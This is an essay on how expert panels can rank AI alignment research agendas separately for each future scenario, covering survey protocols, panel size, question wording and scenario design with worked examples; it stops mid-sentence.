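# Eliciting rankings of alignment research agendas from expert panels, scenario by scenario

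## What a scenario-by-scenario ranking is and why one would want it

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems act as the people who build and use them intend, including systems more capable than their supervisors. The field has many competing lines of research, and a funder who cannot support them all has to decide which matter most. One way to decide is to ask a panel of experts. In a scenario-by-scenario ranking, the panel produces a separate ranking for each of several assumptions about the future. It might rank the lines of research for a world where advanced AI arrives within a few years, then for a world where it takes decades, then for a world where one particular kind of failure is the main danger.

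### Agendas, scenarios and conditional judgments

A *research agenda* is a line of alignment research that someone can fund as a unit. Interpretability, for example, tries to work out what a neural network is computing from its internals. Scalable oversight looks for ways to supervise AI systems whose work people cannot check unaided, often with the help of other AI systems. Dangerous-capability evaluations test whether a model could do serious harm, such as carrying out a cyberattack. Agent foundations is mathematical work on what it means for any agent to have beliefs, goals and decisions, and is the furthest of these four from today's models. Any list of agendas leaves something out. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, Arb Research's catalogue of the field, acknowledges that it mostly captures work that someone could already write a paper about.

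A *timeline* is how long it takes until AI reaches a stated level of capability. The level needs to be stated because people who discuss timelines often have different events in mind. In *Broad Timelines* (2026), an essay for the research group Forethought, Toby Ord's timeline ends with the arrival of AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned and that is doubling the pace of scientific and technological progress. The timeline in Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) ends when AI research and development is fully automated. A panellist could reasonably expect years to pass between these two events.

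A *threat model* is an account of how AI would cause severe harm, such as a misaligned system seizing control or a terrorist using a model to design a pathogen. A *scenario* is a written description of a possible future that the organisers ask panellists to assume, such as a short timeline combined with the threat of a misaligned system seizing control. A *conditional judgment* is a panellist's judgment of an agenda on the assumption that a given scenario holds. It is not a forecast, so someone who gives a short timeline a 5% chance can still say what would be worth funding if it came true.

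### What a single ranking hides

Suppose two panellists, Ana and Ben, rate from 0 to 10 how much good an extra ten million dollars would do for each agenda, once assuming a short timeline and once assuming a long one. They agree on every rating and disagree only about how likely the short timeline is. Ana gives it an 80% chance and Ben gives it 20%.

| Agenda | Short timeline | Long timeline | Ana overall | Ben overall | Average of Ana and Ben |
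|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 4 | 8 | 4.8 | 7.2 | 6.0 |
| Scalable oversight | 7 | 6 | 6.8 | 6.2 | 6.5 |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | 8 | 4 | 7.2 | 4.8 | 6.0 |
| Agent foundations | 2 | 7 | 3.0 | 6.0 | 4.5 |

If *p* is a panellist's probability for the short timeline, the overall value of an agenda is *p* × (short rating) + (1 − *p*) × (long rating). For evaluations, Ana gets 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 4 = 7.2. (The sum makes sense only if a 7 in one column stands for as much good as a 7 in the other.)

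Ana ranks evaluations first, while Ben ranks interpretability first and evaluations last. They disagree only about AI timelines, but someone who saw only their overall lists would conclude that they disagree about research, and might have them debate interpretability. Two people with opposite views of both the research and the future can also produce identical lists.

Averaging the ratings puts scalable oversight first, even though it is top in neither scenario and on neither panellist's list. On these numbers, it is the best single agenda to fund for someone who thinks the two timelines equally likely. But a funder who puts 90% on the short timeline should choose evaluations (7.6 against 6.9). They could work this out from the two columns of conditional ratings, but not from the averaged list.

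Something like this seems to happen with real respondents. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* reports the views of 59 people who attended a February 2026 summit on risks to humanity's survival. It asked whether the community should direct more or fewer resources to various problems, on a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more). The mean for takeover by misaligned AI was −0.14, which is close to neutral, but it combined two groups that disagreed. Respondents who expected artificial general intelligence by 2032 leaned towards more resources, while those who expected it later leaned substantially towards fewer.

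The survey does not quite establish that timelines cause the split, because respondents were grouped by their own forecasts, and those with early forecasts also tended, weakly, to think catastrophe more likely. Asking each person to suppose first an early timeline and then a late one would separate the effect of timelines from that of beliefs about catastrophe. One commenter also noted that some respondents may have pictured a fixed budget and others a growing one, and estimated that the people invited represented perhaps 30% of thinking on the subject.

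### Arguments that the best agenda depends on the future

In a note it labels rough, Forethought separates the probability of a timeline from the expected impact of a strategy given that timeline, which it calls leverage. A funder has to multiply the two. Judging an agenda conditional on a timeline means judging its leverage. The note compares worlds in which the automation of AI research is complete by the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. In the 2027 world there is little time to use anything not already available, so detailed plans built on existing techniques become more valuable. Later dates favour projects that take longer to have an effect, such as building a community of safety researchers in China.

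Most of those examples are strategies in a broad sense rather than alignment agendas. Ord comes closer, listing foundational research, along with founding a field and finishing a PhD, among the activities that can be very valuable but only after some years. Ord thinks quicker options beat most of these over a three-year horizon. Forethought argues that something is lost if some of the slow work is put off until it is clear that there is time for it. This seems right for any work that mainly requires years of time.

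Ranking within scenarios also lets alignment researchers compare agendas without judging how good the world would be afterwards. Forethought estimates that a future without AI takeover would be worth 30% to 50% more if automation came by 2035 than if it came by 2027, mainly because an early arrival carries a greater risk that a handful of people end up with extreme power. By that estimate, cutting takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario does as much good as cutting it by 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 scenario. But within either scenario, the value of the future multiplies the benefit of every agenda that works by lowering takeover risk equally, so it cannot change their order. That value matters only when someone moves money between scenarios, or when an agenda also improves the future in some other way.

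Scenarios can also be defined by how hard alignment turns out to be, as in Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023). In its optimistic scenarios, techniques that existed in 2023 are already largely sufficient. The intermediate ones range from "medium-easy", where the company expected progress from refining Constitutional AI (its method of training a model against written principles), to "medium-hard", where interpretability looked most promising. In the pessimistic scenarios no technique works, and researchers' job is to gather evidence of that and raise the alarm. This is one company's view, several years old and not drawn from a panel, but it has the form of a scenario-by-scenario ranking because the leading agenda changes with the assumed difficulty.

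Raising the alarm does little good unless someone will act on it, so political will matters too. *We need breadth-first AI safety plans*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends plans that branch by scenario and calls a report by Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher the broadest published example. Barnett and Scher take four possible futures and ask what would have to be true for each to end well. According to the post, their preferred course, in which countries build the means to restrict dangerous AI and later halt its development, depends on the fewest conditions. This suggests ranking research that helps governments detect danger and check compliance higher if they are willing to attempt that course, and methods that a single company can apply by itself higher if they are not. That suggestion is an inference, which a panel could test.

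### The case that some agendas are good in nearly every future

Agent foundations scores 2 under the short timeline in the table above. *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, gives a reason to think this score is too low. If capable AI arrives soon, AI systems will do much of the alignment research. People will have to give them problems to work on, and can do that better in a direction that someone has already partly worked out. So a theory that humans could not finish for decades may still be valuable as a starting point, even if timelines are short.

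Commenters disagreed about nearly every step. Some thought AI agents would pursue a direction only if the leaders of AI companies chose to spend computing power on it, so unfashionable theory would be neglected. Others replied that outside researchers could direct publicly available models themselves. The most useful objection was that, although a half-finished paper is better than nothing, short timelines still make such work about ten times less useful, because researchers could spend the same hours on systems that are about to exist. The factor of ten is a guess, but the reasoning holds up because a ranking compares agendas, and an agenda can keep much of its value and still fall behind others.

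This whole exchange concerns one cell of the table. A panel that recorded conditional judgments, with reasons, would show how many experts take each side. An overall ranking would mix their disagreement about agent foundations with their disagreement about dates.

A more general doubt is whether scenarios differ enough to justify separate rankings. Forethought grants that many strategies help across a range of timelines, because a research community that forms around urgent problems can turn to others if AI comes late. Anthropic argued for a portfolio with two broad aims, better techniques for making AI safe and better ways to tell how safe it is, and both are useful in all three of its scenarios. In an August 2026 interview, as summarised by its host, Robert Wiblin, Ord agrees that work aimed at short timelines has special advantages but concludes that broad uncertainty calls for a balanced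 portfolio.

However, it is hard to balance a portfolio without knowing which future each part of it is for. A broad aim can be useful in every future even if some of the agendas that serve it are not. The conditional ratings can show whether a given agenda is robust, meaning useful in every future. Scalable oversight's rating moves by one point between the two invented timelines, while every other agenda's moves by four or five. The averaged list puts scalable oversight first but does not show why.

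The practical objection is harder to dismiss. With ten agendas, six scenarios and two rounds of answers, each panellist has to make 120 judgments. People may answer carelessly about a future they consider far-fetched, or read things into its description that the organisers never intended. And if the six rankings turn out nearly the same, a single ranking would have been almost as useful to the funder. Learning that would justify running the exercise once, but perhaps not every year.

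### What consensus documents do instead

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) came out of an April 2025 conference with more than 100 participants from 11 countries. A committee of eight, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, prepared a draft from the International AI Safety Report and existing statements of research priorities. Participants commented over several rounds, in writing and in person, and the final text covers the points on which they broadly agreed. It sorts technical research into assessing the risks of AI systems, developing systems that people can trust, and controlling systems after deployment, but it does not rank these areas or the research within them.

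*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) goes somewhat further. It adds society's resilience to failures and misuse as a fourth area, and calls some priorities critical in light of the past year, including evaluations and control methods for AI that resists oversight. It also lists the most urgent research directions under seven policy headings, such as cyber misuse and loss of control, which resemble threat models. However, it does not rank the directions within each heading. Loss of control, for example, includes tests that still work when a model knows it is being tested, ways to verify AI systems that supervise other AI, and methods for keeping a model's written reasoning honest and readable. The document does not help a funder who can afford only one of these decide which to choose.

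This follows partly from the purpose. A text that more than 100 people from companies, governments and universities can all accept will tend to leave out whatever they disagree about, and a ranking consists largely of those disagreements. Broad agreement is still useful for other reasons, such as persuading governments that the topics deserve funding.

No published exercise from 2025 or 2026 appears to have ranked alignment agendas separately for each scenario, though a small or private one may exist. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, consulted 53 specialists on 105 research areas but did not ask about each scenario separately. Barnett and Scher set out scenarios but did not consult an expert panel.

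### Two protocols, and the steps of the task

Delphi is a protocol in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and may revise their own answers over several rounds. Anonymity keeps a senior or forceful panellist from swaying the others, and the reasons give people something to respond to besides an average. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Noetel, 2026) reports a Delphi study in which 272 experts assessed 24 risks from AI and judged each more than 5% likely to cause catastrophic outcomes. The study shows that a Delphi on AI can run at a large scale, though its panel assessed risks rather than the research that might reduce them.

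The IDEA protocol is named after its steps: Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate. Each panellist studies the question and gives a private estimate. A facilitator then leads a discussion of the differences, after which everyone gives a second private estimate. The organisers combine the second estimates with a formula, a step known as *pooling*. The discussion is meant to expose misread questions and share evidence. Panellists don't have to agree, and any who still disagree at the end can enter different numbers.

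With either protocol, the whole task runs roughly as follows:

1. Choose the agendas, word the question and recruit the panel.
2. Write the scenarios, and find out what panellists take each one to imply beyond its text.
3. Run the panel, and collect a *rationale*, the written reason for a judgment, along with the ratings or rankings.
4. Guard against *anchoring between scenarios*, the pull of a panellist's answer for one scenario on the answer for the next, and test whether it happened anyway.
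5. Turn the judgments into one ordering per scenario, with agendas that the data cannot separate grouped into *tiers*.
6. Compare the orderings and look for *rank reversals*, where two agendas swap places when the scenario changes. A funder who wants a single list can then weight the scenarios by probability.
7. Publish the orderings with the scenario texts, the rationales and enough data for others to redo the calculation.

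## Choosing the agendas, the question and the panel

### Dividing the field into agendas

A ranking depends heavily on how the organisers divide the field. O'Brien and colleagues, whose survey the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) published in May 2025, split interpretability into several areas. Validating and applying interpretability methods came 13th of 76 ranked areas, while analysing individual features and circuits inside a network came 60th. Only six to eight people rated each, so the exact places mean little. But if a panel gave interpretability a single score, a funder couldn't see such a gap or tell which kind of interpretability to support.

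Finer division costs panellists time, and the scenarios multiply the cost:

answers per panellist = agendas × scenarios × questions × rounds

With ten agendas, four scenarios, one question and one round, each panellist has to give 40 answers. A second question and a second round raise that to 160. The 105 areas in the IAPS survey would need 420 answers across four scenarios, even with one question and one round. O’Brien and colleagues told respondents to allow about ten minutes for a group of three to seven areas, or roughly two minutes an area. At that rate, 40 answers take 80 minutes and 420 take 14 hours. Their respondents could choose how much to do, and assessed about ten areas each.

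Ten or so agendas therefore seems a sensible number for busy volunteers. Splitting an agenda is worth the extra answers mainly when its parts might move up or down the ranking differently between scenarios. Within interpretability, simple probes that flag deception might be ready in two years, while a full account of how a large model works might take twenty. A panel that compares timelines needs those two listed separately.

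Overlapping agendas cause a different problem. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, had experts score 68 possible projects for securing AI systems. Three of the projects concerned sharing information about threats and incidents, and all three scored well enough to make the shortlists. The organisers then merged them into one entry and listed it second for importance, the position of the highest-scoring of the three, although no expert had scored the combined entry. The IAPS list has a similar overlap between monitoring AI agents, which came fourth, and control mechanisms for untrusted models, which came 15th. Organisers can test for overlap before the panel starts by having two people separately file the same twenty grant applications, each under one agenda, and rewording the boundaries between agendas where the two disagree.

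Organisers can draw a first list of agendas from Arb Research's catalogue or *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, but documents like these favour established work. Experts can fill some of the gaps. O'Brien and colleagues consulted about 15 specialists on their list and piloted it, and respondents still proposed 16 directions missing from it.

The CHNRI method, named after the Child Health and Nutrition Research Initiative and widely used in health research, has the experts write the list themselves. *Two decades of the CHNRI method (2006–2025)* (Rudan, 2025), by the researcher who led the method's development, describes its history. In the first 50 exercises, more than 3,000 experts submitted about 10,000 research ideas. The organisers merged duplicates and dropped badly framed ideas, which left 4,282, an average of 86 per exercise. An alignment panel with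 four scenarios would have to merge ideas much more aggressively.

### Importance, tractability or the value of extra money

An agenda can be very important and still be a poor use of the next grant, perhaps because others already fund it or because its progress isn't limited by money. The ranking can therefore depend on whether panellists judge an agenda's total importance (how much good it would do if it succeeded), its tractability (how much progress further work would bring) or the value of giving it a stated extra sum.

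Gekker and colleagues show how large the difference can be. They had 14 experts score the importance of each project and seven others estimate the effort it would take, and they counted existing projects themselves. They then calculated

cost-effectiveness = importance ÷ (effort × (existing efforts + 1))

The added 1 stands for the new project, and the formula assumes that all projects with the same aim share the credit equally. The resulting top ten for cost-effectiveness shares only two projects with the top ten for importance. A national strategy to deter the theft or sabotage of AI systems ranked first for importance, while a public hub of security resources ranked first for cost-effectiveness despite having the lowest importance score of the 20 projects with published scores.

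A funder with money to spend should ask the panel what an extra sum would achieve in each agenda. As a compromise, O'Brien and colleagues asked about importance and tractability separately and multiplied the answers. Noetel's Delphi study of AI risks did not cover tractability.

### The IAPS survey

O'Brien and colleagues invited 515 researchers, mainly people whose papers they had cited as examples of each area. Between December 2024 and March 2025, 53 of them (about 10%) completed at least one assessment. Each respondent picked the broad categories that matched their expertise, then rated the areas within them from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree) on two statements. The first, on importance, was that solving an area's core challenges and implementing the solutions would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage.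 The second, on tractability, was that about $10 million of extra investment over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. Multiplying the two averages gave a "promise" score out of 25.

Evaluation and monitoring scored well, with six of the ten highest scores going to work on evaluating dangerous capabilities. Traditional machine-learning theory came near the bottom. Forecasting which capabilities emerge as models grow came first, with a score of 21.25 (an importance of 5.00 times a tractability of 4.25). But only three people rated its importance and four its tractability. If one of those three had answered 4 instead of 5, the score would have fallen to 19.83 and the area to third place. Detecting hidden capabilities came sixth with 18.59, but it had 16 raters, so its score is much better supported.

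The published list of the 15 most promising areas also departs from the report's stated rule that an area must average at least 4 on both questions. It instead contains the 15 areas with the highest products of the two scores. These include research on safety in multi-agent interactions, which averaged 3.86 on tractability, and research on the mechanisms of reasoning in language models, which averaged 3.50 and also appears in the report's separate table of important but less tractable areas. Exactly 15 areas in the full results meet the rule, but the list leaves out two of them: transparency and communication between agents, and aligning AI with a plurality of values.

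Another 29 areas dropped out because two or fewer people had rated them on one of the questions, so an area's absence from the ranking is not evidence about its merit. The 29 included every area under fairness, ethics and privacy, and evaluations of whether AI can automate AI research, which would matter a great deal in a scenario with a short timeline.

The scale does not measure how much more one area would reduce the risk than another, and adding respondents would not fix this. Someone who strongly agrees that two areas would significantly reduce the risk may still think that one would reduce it ten times as much as the other. The survey also didn't specify a timeline, so respondents assumed their own. AI architectures that people can formally verify had the widest spread of ratings of any area (a variance of 2.6 for importance and 3.0 for tractability, among 12 raters). Different assumed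 timelines might explain some of that disagreement, but there is no way to check this from the survey.

### How a two-year window favours some futures

Progress within two years is roughly the right measure of an agenda if advanced AI arrives in two or three years. But if it takes twenty, an agenda that needs five years would be ranked too low on that measure, even though there would be plenty of time for it. The IAPS ranking is therefore closer to a ranking for short timelines than a general guide.

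O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that their definitions put slower research at a disadvantage, and they separately list areas with high importance and lower tractability. These include controlling access to a model's weights (4.75 for importance, 2.75 for tractability) and eliciting latent knowledge, the attempt to get a model to report what it knows (4.25 and 3.25). The time window does not explain every low score. Respondents rated four areas of deep-learning theory between 2.0 and 2.7 for importance, and the importance question had no deadline. Only three people rated each of these areas, so this is weak evidence.

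Health research seems to show the same effect. Most of the first 50 CHNRI exercises looked ten years ahead, and they tended to favour research on delivering existing treatments. According to Rudan, horizons of 20 to 30 years shifted priorities towards discovering new treatments and adapting them for use. However, only three of the 50 exercises looked more than ten years ahead, and priorities also shifted this way for conditions that lacked good treatments.

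The remedy is to let each scenario set its own deadline. A question might read:

> Assume this scenario. A funder spends $10 million on this agenda, starting now, on top of what others would spend in this scenario. How much would that reduce the chance of the harm described, over the period the scenario covers?

Panellists could answer from 0 (no reduction) to 10 (as much reduction as the best use of the money in any scenario). Because 10 means the same amount in every scenario, ratings can be compared across scenarios.

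### How panellists should answer

Rating is not the only option. For ten agendas and four scenarios, one round with one question requires the following from each panellist:

| Format | Per scenario | Four scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Rate each agenda | 10 ratings | 40 |
| Rank all ten | 10 placements | 40 |
| Compare every pair | 45 choices | 180 |
| Best and worst in sets of four | 30 to 40 choices (15 to 20 sets) | 120 to 160 |
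| Pick three | 3 choices | 12 |

Ratings are quick, allow ties and record how strongly a panellist feels, but people use scales differently. Two panellists with the same opinion may give a 6 and an 8, and, as *You are an expert annotator* (2024) points out, the same person may reinterpret the scale after seeing more examples.

The numbers assigned to each point on a scale can also decide the result. Gekker and colleagues converted their five-point importance scale to −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100, to match the descriptions that experts had seen beside each point. In an invented example, ten experts all give one agenda a 4, while another gets a 5 from three of them and a 3 from the other seven. The plain averages are 4.0 and 3.6, so the first agenda wins. After the conversion they are 10 and 30.7, so the second wins. Neither scoring is wrong, but the organisers should choose one before they see any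 answers and tell the panel what it is.

Comparisons avoid the problem of differing scales. Comparing every pair is thorough, but *n* agendas make *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, a number that grows roughly with the square of the list's length. Best-worst scaling gets most of the same information with less work. A panellist sees four agendas and names the best and the worst. If A is best and D is worst, then A beats B, C and D, and B and C both beat D. Those two answers settle five of the six pairs, all but B against C. An agenda's score is the number of times panellists chose it as best minus the number of times they chose it as worst, all divided by the number of times it appeared. With 20 sets of four, each of ten agendas can appear eight times, so one that is best five times and worst once scores (5 − 1)/8 = 0.5.

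Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017), in *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, compared best-worst scaling with ratings for judging how positive or negative a piece of text is. For the same total number of annotations, best-worst scaling was significantly more reliable. The result may not fully carry over to research agendas, because weighing four of them takes much longer than the few seconds needed to judge the sentiment of a phrase.

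A more serious drawback of best-worst scoring for this task is that it cannot show that every agenda would do less good in one scenario than in another. Every set contributes one best and one worst, so the scores in each scenario average zero when all agendas appear equally often. Rankings and "pick three" have the same drawback. These methods are adequate for a funder who only wants a separate ordering for each scenario, but not for one who wants to combine the orderings.

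Ratings therefore look like the best default. Panellists can then see their own ratings in order and break any ties, which gives a full ranking for little extra work. "Pick three" is a quick check, because a panellist whose three picks are not their three highest ratings has probably misunderstood something. Panellists could also divide a budget. In a 2009 consultation that Rudan describes, 16 representatives of health funders ranked research priorities and also split an imaginary $100 between the priorities, and the two methods gave broadly similar results.

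### How many experts it takes

The best-known evidence on panel size comes from a CHNRI exercise on newborn health, in which 91 people judged 205 research ideas against five criteria, such as whether a study could answer the question and how much disease the result might prevent. They answered yes (1), no (0) or undecided (0.5), or left the answer blank if they did not know enough. In *Setting health research priorities using the CHNRI method*, Yoshida, Rudan and Cousens (2016) drew 1,000 random panels of each size from the 91, with replacement, and compared each panel's ranking with that of the full group.

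The top 20 ideas of a typical 15-expert panel included 12 of the full group's top 20, compared with about two expected by chance. With about 55 experts, the overlap rose to 15, and larger panels brought little improvement. The correlation between the panel's and the full group's rankings of all 205 ideas reached 0.95 at 45 experts. The common advice that a collective ranking becomes stable at 45 to 55 people comes from these results.

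With 55 experts, a quarter of the top 20 still differs from the full panel's top 20, and the researchers call their threshold of 15 out of 20 arbitrary. The test also measures agreement with the full panel, not accuracy, so a panel with a shared blind spot can settle on a bad ranking. It covers only one exercise, with 205 ideas. A list of ten agendas might need fewer experts if the agendas are far apart in value, or more if they are close. Organisers can estimate how many they need by resampling their own panel in the same way, separately for each scenario.

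A newer test supports slightly larger panels. In *Sample size in multistakeholder Delphi surveys*, Manyara, Purvis and colleagues (2024) resampled three large health surveys and checked how often a smaller panel gave an item the same median rating as the full one. Panels of 20 matched the full panel on 68% of items, panels of 40 on 76%, and panels of 60 to 80 on about 80%. Going from 80 to 160 people added only three percentage points. They suggest that 20 to 30 people may be enough for each distinct group, such as researchers or patients, though panels of that size matched on only 64% to 77% of items.

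These figures are for panellists who rate every item, which alignment specialists may be unable to do. The 53 respondents to the IAPS survey produced only about five assessments per area. If organisers want 45 ratings of each agenda, and each panellist knows enough to rate half of the list, they need 90 panellists in the final round. If a fifth drop out between rounds, they need about 113 in the first. At the IAPS response rate of 10%, they would have to send more than 1,100 invitations, over twice as many as O'Brien and colleagues sent. The early CHNRI exercises had response rates above 60%, and at 60% about 190 invitations would be enough. Personal invitations and payment might improve the ranking more than any refinement of the formula.

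### Who should be on the panel

A panel's composition can matter as much as its size. When Yoshida and colleagues split their 91 scorers into groups, researchers and non-researchers shared only 10 of their top 20 ideas, and people from richer and poorer countries shared only 8. Some of this difference is chance variation between small groups, but Yoshida and colleagues thought the difference by country was larger than chance would explain. In alignment, the similar divide might be between company staff, academics and independent theorists, or between people who expect advanced AI soon and people who do not.

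Low response rates make this worse, because the people who answer may differ from those who do not. Yoshida and colleagues did not solve the problem, but suggested comparing people who reply at once with those who reply only after reminders. If the two groups rank agendas differently, the people who never replied might differ too. Someone who finds a scenario absurd may decline to take part. Recording each panellist's timeline and main worry at the start at least shows whether one view dominates the panel.

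Specialists know most about an agenda and also have the most to gain from a high rating. O'Brien and colleagues recruited researchers who had written about each area and let them choose which areas to rate. Because the survey was anonymous, the team could not check whether respondents favoured their own fields. This possible bias also weakens the encouraging finding that 52 of the 53 respondents rated at least one area as both important and tractable, since researchers are likely to think well of the field they chose.

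There is evidence for relying on specialists. *Setting health research priorities using the CHNRI method* (Rudan, Yoshida and colleagues, 2016) tested collective knowledge with factual questions. By Rudan's later account, a group's average answer was close to the truth within its own speciality and entirely inaccurate in someone else's. Letting unsure people abstain improved the average. These experiments show that specialists know more about their own field, but nobody's grant depended on the answers, so the results don't show that specialists judge their own work fairly. If specialists rate only their own area, they never compare it with others, and an area with generous raters will outrank one with harsh raters.

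A reasonable compromise is to have everyone rate every agenda they understand, record who works on what, and calculate the ranking with and without insiders' ratings of their own agendas. Suppose 20 people rate an agenda, and the five who work on it each give it 9 while the rest each give it 6. Its average is 6.75 with the insiders' ratings and 6 without them. A rival agenda that averages 6.5 and has no insiders on the panel would rank below it if the insiders' ratings are counted and above it if they aren't.

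Organisers have interests as well. Three of the researchers behind *AI Security Priorities* work for Irregular, a company that sells security testing and audits, and specifications for security testing came second in the paper's published cost-effectiveness list. This doesn't prove bias, because outside experts scored importance and effort, but Irregular's researchers did help design the method. Gekker and colleagues disclosed the conflict and gave the disclosure to independent reviewers, who had to consider whether the scoring could favour the company.

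Bringing in AI experts from outside alignment would dilute these interests, but many of them do not know the agendas. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, mostly academics. Of these, 58% had never heard of scalable oversight or had only heard the name, and 63% were equally unfamiliar with instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same things, such as their own survival. Among those who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, 15% agreed that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest. This may be because learning about the subject makes people worry, or because worried people read more about it. About 10% of those invited responded, and Field notes that people already interested in safety may have been more likely to do so,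 in which case familiarity among AI experts as a whole would be even lower.

Generalists can still contribute if they get a page on each agenda, written by someone who works on it and checked by someone who doubts it, and can leave ratings blank. The pooling method then has to account for different people having rated different agendas, but this is better than including guesses from people who have only just heard of an agenda. If there are enough people for groups of 20 to 30, the organisers can publish the specialists' and generalists' rankings separately so that a funder can see whether they differ.

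## Writing the scenarios and handling disagreement about what they imply

### How much detail to include

Suppose the organisers ask a panel to assume that advanced AI arrives by 2030 and that the main danger is a misaligned system seizing control. One panellist pictures a company whose next chatbot turns out far better than anyone expected. Another pictures a secret government project. A third takes it for granted that AI systems have been doing most AI research since 2028. All three rate interpretability, and the organisers average the ratings as if everyone had answered the same question. (The "pragmatic mitigations" wording in Noetel's Delphi study of AI risks is similarly brief.)

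A panellist's *reading* of a scenario is what they take it to imply beyond its text. A longer text leaves less room for different readings, but each added detail is something else a panellist may think is wrong. Suppose a scenario adds five details to the headline "short timelines", and a panellist who accepts the headline gives each detail a 70% chance, independently of the others. The chance that all five hold is 0.7⁵, or about 17%. A funder who wanted to know about short timelines in general then gets an answer that covers, by that panellist's estimate, about a sixth of them. Details also influence the rankings. If the text mentions a model that hid its goals from its testers, panellists will probably rank work on detecting deception near the top, largely because the organisers included that detail.

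Energy researchers have run into both problems. *Too early to pick winners* (Diaz Anadon, Baker and colleagues, 2014) pooled estimates from three teams that had asked experts how far government research funding could cut the cost of energy technologies by 2030. To compare the solar estimates, Diaz Anadon and colleagues assumed that every solar plant produces 12% of its maximum output over a year, a figure that came from the experts in the European study. Most of the American experts had much higher figures in mind, so the pooled estimates show solar electricity as much more expensive than those experts expected. Conditions that specify only government funding also leave open how private companies and China would respond, and Diaz Anadon and colleagues doubted that the experts or anyone else could easily disentangle those effects.

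A reasonable rule is to specify a detail only if changing it could change the order of the agendas and panellists would otherwise assume different things about it. The name of the leading company probably wouldn't affect the order, so it can be left out. Organisers should also list what they have left open on purpose, since panellists can't otherwise tell a deliberate gap from an oversight.

### What an alignment scenario has to settle

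At least five variables seem likely to pass both tests.

| Variable | Assumptions panellists might make | Why the order might change |
|---|---|---|
| Date | AI matches human experts by 2030, or is far beyond them by then | Slow agendas need time before the danger arrives |
| Kind of AI | Descendants of today's language models, or something new | Tools built for today's models may not carry over |
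| Who leads | One company with a two-year lead, or several in a close race | A company with a long lead can afford slow or expensive safety methods |
| Political will | Governments ask for safety tests, or are ready to halt development | A halt needs ways to check that everyone complies |
| Research done by AI | People set the pace, or AI multiplies their output | Work that AI can do and people can check gets cheaper |

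A scenario's date has to be for a stated event, and one date may not be enough. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2024) questioned 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics. The two groups almost agreed on the chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, with medians of 88% and 90%. But the worried group's median year for AI displacing humans as the main force determining the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. If a scenario gave a date only for the first event, these groups would still be imagining very different worlds.

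Scenarios need to describe political will with similar care, because different actors can want different things. In 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a voluntary global slowdown in developing the most advanced models. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, while Donald Trump and Nvidia's Jensen Huang opposed it. A panellist who reads that "leaders take the risk seriously" might take "leaders" to mean those of the companies, the government or both.

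How much research AI does is probably the easiest variable to word badly. In November 2026 the nonprofit evaluator METR published an assessment of Anthropic that drew on the company's internal data. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed roughly 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI and was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause.

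Other measures give very different numbers. In informal polls, which METR considered very weak evidence, staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as without AI. A few months earlier, Anthropic had announced that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated from that figure that coding agents had more than doubled a researcher's total output, assuming the code was as good as before. So even for one company within one year, a scenario in which "AI greatly speeds up research" could mean a factor of 2, 8 or 12.

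Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* defines a fourfold speed-up from AI as one where the company would be equally happy with AI or with no AI and staff who did everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking. A commenter on Redwood Research's blog warned against a more obvious measure, the fraction of work that AI does, because having AI changes which work a company takes on.

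How much AI speeds up alignment research can matter as much as the date. Suppose 20 people work on an agenda from the start of 2027 to the end of 2030. They put in 80 researcher-years, but if AI triples what each of them can do, they get the equivalent of 240. If the agenda needs 200, it is feasible only with the speed-up, and not even then if most of the time goes on steps that AI can't shorten. The speed-up may also differ between agendas. METR's estimate rests on tasks whose results are easy to check, so an agenda with checkable results might gain more than a conceptual one such as agent foundations. A scenario should therefore give one figure for the pace of AI progress and another for what AI adds to alignment research.

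### Learning that a scenario is true, or supposing that someone makes it true

A panellist asked to assume a scenario can imagine *learning* that it is true and revise their other beliefs to fit, or they can *suppose* that someone brings it about and revise only their beliefs about what would follow.

*Forecasting biosecurity risks from LLMs*, a summary of a Forecasting Research Institute study, includes a precise condition that still has this ambiguity. The institute surveyed 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts. The median expert thought that if AI met certain benchmarks, such as matching teams of experts on a virology troubleshooting test, the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths would rise from 0.3% to 1.5%. Presumably the experts took the score as a sign of how much the AI could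 help an attacker. If a company got the same score by training a model on the answers, the condition would be met but the risk would hardly change.

Timelines work the same way, because learning that AI will arrive soon is also evidence about what kind of AI it will be. Suppose a panellist thinks it equally likely that advanced AI will descend from today's language models or be something new. They give it a 45% chance of arriving by 2030 in the first case and 5% in the second. If they learn that it will arrive by 2030, Bayes' rule gives the probability that it descends from today's models as

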